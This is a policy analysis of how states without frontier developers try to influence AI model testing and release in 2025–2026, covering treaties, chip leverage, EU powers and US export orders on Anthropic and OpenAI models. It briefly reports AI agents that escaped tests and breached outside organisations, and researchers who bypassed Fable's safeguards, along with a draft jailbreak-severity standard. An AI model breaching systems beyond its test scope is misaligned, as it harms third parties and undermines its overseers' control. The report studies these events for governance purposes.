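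## The dispute over how much influence outside states have, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers and campaigners have disagreed about whether governments without a frontier developer can influence how American and Chinese companies build their models, or should put their effort elsewhere. Both sides can cite the case of Britain, which lost its early access to American models in September 2026 and got it back within weeks.

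### Leicht's case for working on deployment

The bluntest sceptic is Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on AI and geopolitics. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he tells safety campaigners outside the two home states to stop trying to influence development.

Leicht begins by arguing that a law that reaches foreign companies through the consumer market works best the first time a government tries it, while few politicians are paying attention. Mid-level officials settle the details, companies adjust, and the rules are hard to remove by the time anyone powerful objects. He thinks European privacy law may have succeeded this way. But governments already treat AI as a strategic matter, and the US government watches anyone who regulates American companies.

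Leicht has some respect for the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. But he expects developers to enlist the US government against any rule they find too burdensome, and he doubts that the Code reveals much more than California's law does. He expects even less from the UN. In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on verifiable bans on the most dangerous uses and capabilities. Leicht could not see an American government letting other countries dictate its AI policy. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not concluded such an agreement.

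He also thinks that trying has drawbacks. Some American politicians have come to associate AI safety with European regulation, which makes safety laws harder to defend in the United States. And if a campaigner in Berlin asks the German government to use its influence in Washington for a global cause, ministers who want help with Germany's own problems may stop listening.

Leicht wants the same people to work on how their countries use AI. Governments could fund defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, which may strike first in rich countries with unprepared governments. They could also plan for lost jobs. The United States can tax OpenAI to compensate workers its models replace, but Portugal may lose jobs without having such a company to tax.

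This programme depends on developers more than Leicht acknowledges. A hospital in Lagos can prepare for a model with new hacking skills only if someone warns it. How early that warning comes depends partly on whether the developer tests the model and releases it in stages. A government that stops trying to influence releases therefore loses some control over how much time its own defenders have to prepare.

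Leicht wrote before August 2026, when the European Commission gained its powers over models. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and both companies have answered. But American export control orders delayed the EU's tests of Claude Mythos for months, much as Leicht would have predicted. The Commission has not yet fined a developer or blocked a model, so nobody knows whether its rules would survive American pressure if it did.

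### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, also think binding global rules are close to impossible for now, but they expect that a disaster could change this. Writing for Chatham House, a British think tank, they describe four barriers:

- The United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights.
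- International bodies cannot enforce what they agree, and those that decide by consensus tend to settle for the weakest text.
- Companies have far more money, computers and specialists than the officials who regulate them.
- Governments no longer share enough trusted information to agree on how large the risks are.

A crisis can weaken several of these barriers at once, because leaders have to act quickly, the public is watching, and opponents find it harder to block a decision. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 led to conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War rivalry had prevented. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine AI equivalents, such as a freeze in financial markets or an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target.

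They do not expect a crisis to produce good rules automatically, because governments responded to COVID-19 in a disjointed way and the chance to act after a crisis soon passes. They therefore want governments to draft treaty modules now, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give testing institutes formal duties in an emergency. They also want developers to prepare ways to shut down or patch a model quickly, and officials in rival countries to keep direct lines open, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

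Earlier rule-making only partly supports them. Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone followed the Cuban missile crisis, but governments negotiated the Cartagena Protocol without any disaster from modified crops, and the Council of Europe opened its data protection treaty for signature in 1981 without a comparable shock. In the last two cases, officials acted on a worry about the future and accepted a compromise.

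A crisis could also leave outside states with less influence. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that authority tends to concentrate in an emergency. If an American model caused the damage, the authority, the weights and the engineers would mostly be in the United States. Outside states such as Indonesia might then receive finished rules, as the White House's request to withhold models from Britain suggests. They therefore have more reason to prepare than to wait. When AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, the Commission could demand answers because it already had a law and an office.

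### Building a frontier model together

In November 2025, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed that outside governments could own a model if they cannot influence other people's. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills and resources. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) credits research institutions in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

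Abecassis and colleagues think these countries otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access, pay more or expose its data. One that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but developers' home states may stop them from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

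The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. The cost of running it grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the hardware for a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They doubt that any bridge power could keep up alone, but think a group could, much as European countries built Airbus together.

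In October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if all five opened on time, their combined chip count could be less than half the American figure for 2025, although each newer chip would be more powerful. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership could choose its research bets carefully, as DeepSeek and Mistral did, instead of matching American spending.

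Their evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher who has spent fifteen years at Google in California. The partnership would have to persuade such people to move and then to stay.

Leicht supports building a model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he argued that countries without their own frontier models take on AI's risks and miss most of its benefits. According to the interviewer, Tom Reed, Leicht estimates that a full programme would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or six times the projected price of a leading cluster in 2028. The two figures are compatible because a full programme needs much more than one cluster,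 but they suggest that the EU's commitments of just over €20 billion would be only a start.

Others think the money would not be enough. Forethought, a research organisation, advises governments against trying to catch up with the United States because it looks so hard. It recommends investing instead in factories, robots and semiconductors, which advanced AI will need. In a separate paper on sovereign AI, Chatham House predicts that the EU will not become a frontier leader, though pooling resources would give its members more bargaining power.

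The owners of a shared model would directly control its testing and release. They could, for instance, let Kenya's institute examine it before launch. They would have no such control over OpenAI or Alibaba, and the new developer might feel the same pressure to release quickly. Most African and Latin American governments would still be customers unless the founders gave them a vote.

### A treaty without the superpowers

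Some campaigners want to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they think nobody knows how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its first article would require each member to ban the development of superintelligence on its territory, along with research that materially advances it. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop such work in countries that had not joined.

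This leaves the problem of how to bring in the United States and China. Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, propose that middle powers start without them. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world economic output and world population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed limits in its research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an imminent threat and claim a right of self-defence. As the group grew, outsiders would lose more by staying out, until one superpower joined to put pressure on the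 other.

The Tlatelolco treaty shows that a group of states can bind itself first and let others join later. But the nuclear powers lost almost nothing by respecting its nuclear-weapon-free zone, whereas this agreement would mean asking the United States and China to give up what they regard as a decisive advantage. Members would also have to make large sacrifices long before the agreement worked. For example, a German manufacturer might have to give up American AI services while its competitor in Texas kept them.

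Leicht praises the plan for describing honestly what forcing a superpower to stop would require, but he thinks it also shows that nobody can do it. The members have no way to back down partway, and any of them could gain a great deal by leaving and making its own deal with Washington. India and the EU, the two most obvious founders, have been moving closer to the United States, and both have joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

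The self-defence clause is the hardest part to justify. The UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model qualifies. Supporters reply that a superintelligence could give its owner permanent dominance, or kill everyone, and that it would be too late to act once an attack came. Anyone who accepts that premise will find very large sacrifices reasonable, but most governments have not accepted it.

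### Gaining from the middle position

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about what single states can do. She writes about "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and ties to both superpowers but cannot impose rules on either. Because even developers cannot fully explain how a model reaches its answers, trust has to come from audits, certificates and disclosure. Drug regulators similarly can approve a medicine based on trials without knowing exactly how it works. A country that both superpowers trust could do some of the checking of AI models.

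Tran describes a different strategy in each of three countries. South Korea's is to delay and hedge. It is the world's second-largest semiconductor producer, sells heavily to China and depends on the United States for its security. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China.

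Singapore works with different partners on different subjects and writes frameworks that fit several countries' rules. India tries to change the focus of discussion. As G20 host in 2023, it moved attention from precaution towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later AI negotiations.

These gains are real, but they are mostly in access, time or wording. The Korean waivers protected factories and did not affect how anyone tested a model. They were also fragile. The US government announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw them, and later issued licences for a year at a time. Tran counts South Korea's place in the top tier of an American export scheme as further protection, but Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* reported that the Trump administration had already dropped that scheme.

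The certification idea is more relevant to frontier models. If an American and a Chinese developer each promised to test for bioweapons risk, and neither government believed the other's report, Singapore could offer to examine both models. It would still need access from both companies and permission from governments that regard the details as a security matter. Tran does not claim to have shown that a middle position causes influence, and three selected cases could not show this.

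### What twenty governments have written down

Much of this debate concerns what governments might do, but Schwab and colleagues examined what governments had done by 30 July 2026. Their sample includes the EU, four European countries (Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland), four countries in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and eight others (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates). The researchers chose them for regional spread, importance and the languages the team could read, so the results do not represent all states without a frontier developer.

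Five researchers searched laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills for rules aimed at general-purpose AI. They read each relevant text in full and recorded its provisions in four areas, noting details such as who had to act, at what stage and with what legal force. When a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded an absence. They ended up with 101 documents, 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

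| Area | What the researchers found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of systemic risk | Provisions in sixteen jurisdictions; 46 percent give the task to a public authority | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the result to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | 136 provisions, six of them binding | 90 provide for self-assessment; most set no standard for passing |
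| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183 provisions, including 127 prohibitions | 56 percent of prohibitions name no way to detect a breach |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own | Only three provisions set both a deadline and a penalty |

The study gives the number of jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas as sixteen in its abstract but fifteen in its conclusion. To reach sixteen, it seems to have counted EU law as Germany's and included an evaluation provision for Taiwan that, according to another passage, Taiwan lacks.

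The EU, with 26, and Brazil, with 18, account for more than half of the 85 binding provisions, while ten jurisdictions have none. Binding provisions often impose no duty on the company that built the model. This is true of all twelve in Britain, which are in laws on online safety and crime. One of Brazil's rules requires its courts to report serious problems with generative AI within 72 hours, which may protect litigants but imposes no duty on developers such as OpenAI.

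South Korea may be an exception to the study's conclusion that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as binding on a model's developer. But South Korea's strictest rules cover fewer models than the EU's. They apply only to models that pass the threshold of 10^26 training operations, are state of the art, and meet a test of severity. A model trained with half that many operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category.

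Companies sometimes follow guidance that is not legally binding. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after a consumer agency recommended it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates can get banks to follow its guidance because it licenses them. In all three examples, the authorities already had leverage over local firms or suppliers, which a ministry rarely has over a laboratory in California.

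The study has other limits. A language model, Claude Opus, helped extract 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated texts. The researchers checked every field against the original, though they lacked strong Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean. They left out defence and national security, where governments often act through unpublished rules, so the study cannot show whether a defence ministry has its own terms with a developer. They also based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. Because they usually counted each section of a document as one provision, a long guide can count for more than a short, strict law.

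The data support Leicht's account of what governments currently do. Outside the EU and, to some extent, South Korea, these states mostly regulate banks, platforms, public offices and other users of AI. Schwab and colleagues remark that these states have already made the change he recommends. The data also lend some support to Wilkinson and colleagues' point about weak institutions. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

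Negotiators would have to write most of a treaty on dangerous AI capabilities from scratch. The researchers found only one prohibition on helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with AI, and none on offensive hacking ability. No prohibition specified how capable a model must be before the ban applied.

But a count of existing rules cannot show that outside states are unable to influence developers. Many have barely tried, and the study missed the largest attempt because it stopped collecting texts three days before the Commission's powers began. Smaller states might use those powers indirectly. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to keep databases of serious incidents and share them with the AI Office, which can demand answers from a developer. The AI Office could then choose to question a developer about a failure in Nairobi.

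### Lithography machines and chips

A few outside governments control parts of the chip supply chain that frontier developers cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, which supply much of the memory that AI processors need.

| Government | How it has used this position | What it would risk by withholding supplies |
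|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure | About €10 billion of ASML's yearly sales if China retaliated; light sources from San Diego if the United States did |
| Taiwan | Briefly restricted chip exports to South Africa in 2025 in a dispute over its office there | Tariffs, and support from its main arms supplier |
| South Korea | Bargained for American waivers for its factories in China | The Chinese market, which took more than half of its chip exports in 2024, or American military protection |

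None of the three governments appears to have made exports conditional on how a developer tests or releases its models. The Dutch controls concern military and security risks. Taiwan restricted exports to South Africa over a dispute about diplomatic status, and suspended the restrictions within days.

An embargo would also be a clumsy way to obtain a safety test. ASML sells to chipmakers, not to OpenAI, so a Dutch ban would first hurt TSMC and Samsung. Machines already in their factories would keep running for some time, and developers would keep the chips they had. An American laboratory could go many months without a shortage, and might release several new models in that time. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster but do even more damage to ASML's own customers.

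At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China retaliated within days by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but carmakers use them widely, and Honda soon had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

A supplier can also lose its influence by using it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts how Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea then developed its own suppliers. Liu proposes that small groups of countries combine complementary strengths so that no member could easily coerce the rest. One existing supply chain for optical chip components joins French, Israeli, American and Swedish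 companies. That arrangement might discourage an embargo, but the American member could also discourage its partners from putting pressure on Washington.

Leicht accepts that chip-supplying countries have real influence over AI development, but thinks using it to halt development would be "economically suicidal". In an earlier essay, he called controls on ASML's machines a "desperation move". His critics mostly want to use the threat of cutting off supplies for other purposes. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that allies pool their positions in the supply chain to secure access to frontier models. Chatham House similarly advises governments with a specialised industry to use it to bargain for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. If those deals succeeded, more countries would have access to the models, but developers would not have to change how they test them.

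A smaller request would be easier to grant. South Korea already has a testing institute and belongs to the international network. In its next negotiation over chips or tariffs, it could ask the US government not to obstruct the institute's early access to new models, and ask developers to let the institute test those models in Korean before release. This would take American companies a few days of staff time, and South Korea would not have to threaten to stop shipments. Britain recovered its access through lobbying, although its chip industry is less important than South Korea's.

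## Who decided the release of new models, April to August 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but considered it too good at hacking to release to the public. European, British and Japanese officials wanted it because the same skill helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. By the time Britain lost its early access in September, other foreign governments and banks had spent five months trying to get any access to the most advanced American models.

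| Model and launch date | First users | Who limited access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | About 50 partners | Anthropic | About 150 more organisations from June |
| Fable 5, 9 June | The public | US government, from 12 June | Return worldwide on 1 July |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | A few trusted partners | Anthropic, then also the US government | Over 100 American organisations from 26 June, the first foreign ones by mid-July |
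| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the White House's request | General release on 9 July |

### Companies choose where and when to release

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos*. Britain's AI Security Institute also received the model and published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

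No government outside the United States had a vote on this list. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the 150 additional organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements, and each maintained software whose failure could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not require partners to meet that threshold, but an attack that shut down every bank in Kenya would affect fewer people, because the country's population is below 60 million.

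The criteria make sense if the aim is to protect the most people with a limited number of users. Many of the new partners also supply software to governments and companies elsewhere, so a fix made in California can protect a hospital in Lagos. But the hospital's own systems may have flaws that no partner is looking for, and Nigeria's government had no say in whether anyone would check those systems.

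The timing of access mattered as much as the list of organisations that received it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Organisations that got access in April could use that time to repair their systems, while a bank that waited until September would have lost much of it.

### Companies can decline voluntary terms

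In its talks with Anthropic that spring, the European Commission could ask for access to Mythos but could not yet compel the company to grant it. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, and that the company declined, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups then wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access.

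George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks, wrote to the Commission that month to offer a model with skills similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, businesses and governments, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Retail Banker International reported that Britain's institute had tested both companies' models and found that they performed similarly. Competition between developers thus gave European officials a comparable model to study, but it did not oblige Anthropic to share its own.

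Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. One open question was how much access the American company would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. ENISA had reason to care about this because the model's output could amount to a list of weaknesses in European networks.

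On 1 July the Commission said that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Newman that ENISA had Mythos 5 (*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The agency may use Mythos 5 only for defence (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

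OpenAI, by contrast, gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* compares this with the five months between Anthropic's first announcement and ENISA's access. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because for part of the summer it also needed the US government's agreement.

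The Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic, but they took effect five weeks before ENISA got access, so they may well have helped. They may help less with a model that a developer never sells in Europe, because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the EU market. A developer that shares a model only with a few American firms could argue that the AI Office has no right to see it.

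The Commission and ENISA are also preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models and a secure testing platform, which should be ready by the end of 2026. The platform would leave the next developer with one less issue to negotiate.

### Companies answer first to their home state

At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing. It was concerned about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new partners with the government. When the company added 150 organisations in June, it said it had worked closely with US officials first.

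In April Anthropic promised British banks access to its Mythos model as early as the following week. In late May Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that they still did not have it. He said Anthropic was willing to provide it, but access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. He could not explain why the process differed from one company to another.

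Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the government, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that by mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Some American banks in London could therefore use a tool that their British competitors could not. Rees wanted Britain to build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in China and France.

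Japan's government asked the United States to give the country's three largest banks access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 12 May the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Bessent had probably told the banks that day that they would get the model, according to The Star's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). A source expected them to have it in about two weeks, according to Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the banks confirmed this at the time.

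Japan began preparing its defences before it had the model. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her cabinet to strengthen protection for banks and utilities, and officials scheduled a first meeting with the central bank and the three lenders for that week, according to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale. The company had spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private specialists.

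At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. British users also lost access to Fable, although their government's institute had helped to test it.

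The Trump administration had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic could refuse a request from its home government, much as it had refused the European Parliament, but not an order under export law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the United States' use of export controls on frontier models.

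American organisations got the models back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic still had to coordinate with Washington about international partners for Mythos 5.

When Anthropic announced the models' return, it also promised US agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious misuse, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for their own tests. It made no similar promises to other governments. At a hearing on 14 July, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on American AI, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The company had agreed to attend this time, but the US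 government had made the decisions the members were asking about.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the White House acted because the model's hacking skills resembled those of Mythos.

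OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. In practice, OpenAI shared the names of possible customers and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). American government testers examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

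The White House denied that it had approved anything. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official pointed to an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, which rules out mandatory licences and directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show them powerful models up to 30 days before release.

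Formally, the decision was OpenAI's. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had acquired an informal licensing system without consistent rules. He was not a neutral critic, because he had just taken a job at OpenAI. But in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the government's decision to act and still complained that nobody had defined what makes a model safe to release.

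An informal system is harder for a foreign government to deal with than a strict one. If Washington had published criteria, Japan could have argued that its banks met them, or asked to add a test in Japanese. Instead it could only lobby. Groups of states have long discussed staged release as a way to manage dangerous models. The United States put it into practice within a few weeks. Its own officials reviewed the customers, and no other government took part.

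### Companies hold the evidence

Foreign regulators could not tell whether the June order was justified. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The order gave no details, and at first even Anthropic had only a verbal account of the government's evidence.

Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which the American order did not cover. If Anthropic was right, the order denied foreigners a skill they could easily get elsewhere. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and regulators in Brussels or Tokyo could not try the technique on Fable while it was offline.

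In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had breached outside organisations during tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Foreign regulators could learn only what the companies published or chose to tell them. They could not search the companies' records for other cases, check how many test runs had gone wrong, or find out whether anyone had ignored a warning. Until August this was true even of the EU. On 9 September Anthropic published a further assessment of four of its models, including Mythos 5. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public knowledge only the next day.

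The EU can now obtain evidence beyond what developers choose to give it. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can report problems to the AI Office anonymously, in any EU language. Companies that build products on a model can also file a formal complaint against its developer, though not anonymously. These reports and complaints could help a regulator work out what to ask.

### The home state can retaliate

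In July the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The fine was unrelated to frontier models, but the threat came just before the Commission gained its powers to fine AI developers.

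A regulator has to consider that a developer's home state can retaliate against an industry unrelated to AI. If the United States answered a fine on OpenAI with a tariff on cars, German manufacturers would lose money over a decision about model testing and would ask their government to stop it. A large group of states can spread such a cost better than Kenya or Chile could alone, but it also gives the other side more governments to pressure.

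Developers may not be able to get this help whenever they want. Trump made the threat in the Google case, and Soares does not report that Google asked for it. Anthropic's relations with the administration were poor for much of the year. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The US government had just taken Anthropic's models offline and might not have started a trade dispute on the company's behalf.

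Campaigners and researchers feared that the threat would make the Commission too cautious, and urged it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If she is right, a period of silence from the Commission after Trump's threat could lead developers to conclude that its powers matter less than they appear to.

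### Why companies may want common rules

Developers also have reasons to support rules that other states could help to write. The June order cut customers off from Fable for 18 days while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. As Bove points out, investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off at will. A clear rule would reduce that risk and impose the same costs on competitors.

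Anthropic responded to the order by calling for a transparent process, set out in law, through which governments could block unsafe releases. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to hold back dangerous models but had kept the decision for themselves. Anthropic was now willing to let a government make the final decision. When the models returned, it asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers".

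OpenAI objected to making government approval of customers the "long-term default". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said it wanted a repeatable process and complained that the current process kept the best tools from global partners, among others. That month, Google published a policy framework calling for government-supervised audits of frontier models. Most leading Western developers had also signed the EU's Code of Practice.

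A common rule could also save these companies money. If twenty governments each designed their own test for hacking skills, a developer would have to prepare for all twenty, and it would prefer a single test that every government accepted. The members of a coalition could therefore offer to recognise the same evidence if the developer let them help decide what that evidence must contain.

Anthropic has begun to draft one such standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate the severity of a jailbreak on four questions:

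- How much more can the attacker do than with tools that already exist?
- How many different kinds of attack does the jailbreak make possible?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find the jailbreak?

By this standard, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first question if weaker models could find the same flaws. That score would support Anthropic's view of the June order, which is a good reason for governments not to leave drafting the standard to developers. Governments could still find the standard useful. For instance, Kenya's testing institute might show that a jailbreak that takes fifty attempts in English works on the first try in Swahili, and ask for a higher rating.

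But the companies made most of these requests to Washington. Anthropic hoped that its work with the US government could become a template for international coordination. If one government and a few American companies wrote that template, Brazil or Indonesia could only accept it or go without. Companies that want the same rules everywhere may also want those rules to be light. Their support for uniform rules gives other governments an opening to negotiate, but it is weak evidence of how strict a rule they would accept.

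### The Financial Stability Board's request

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's banks and markets. On 31 August he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the effect of AI on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the financial system, and that many countries had no way to manage the deployment of advanced models. Seers reported that he also said supporting safe and responsible release "on a global basis" should be a priority.

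In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) had accepted that some restriction on access to the models is an important way to manage the risks. He objected to each country managing them alone. Banks in different countries use the same software suppliers and pay one another all day, so an attack on a bank that could not check its systems may disrupt banks that could. He had also called for international coordination on testing models before wider deployment, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*.

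The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over AI developers, and its standards do not bind its members. In the spring, Bailey asked Anthropic to present Mythos Preview to the board's members, a request the company could decline. The board's draft advice on AI, published for consultation in June, sets out twelve practices to strengthen risk management in the financial sector. Banks can use the advice to choose and supervise models, but it does not give them early access to any.

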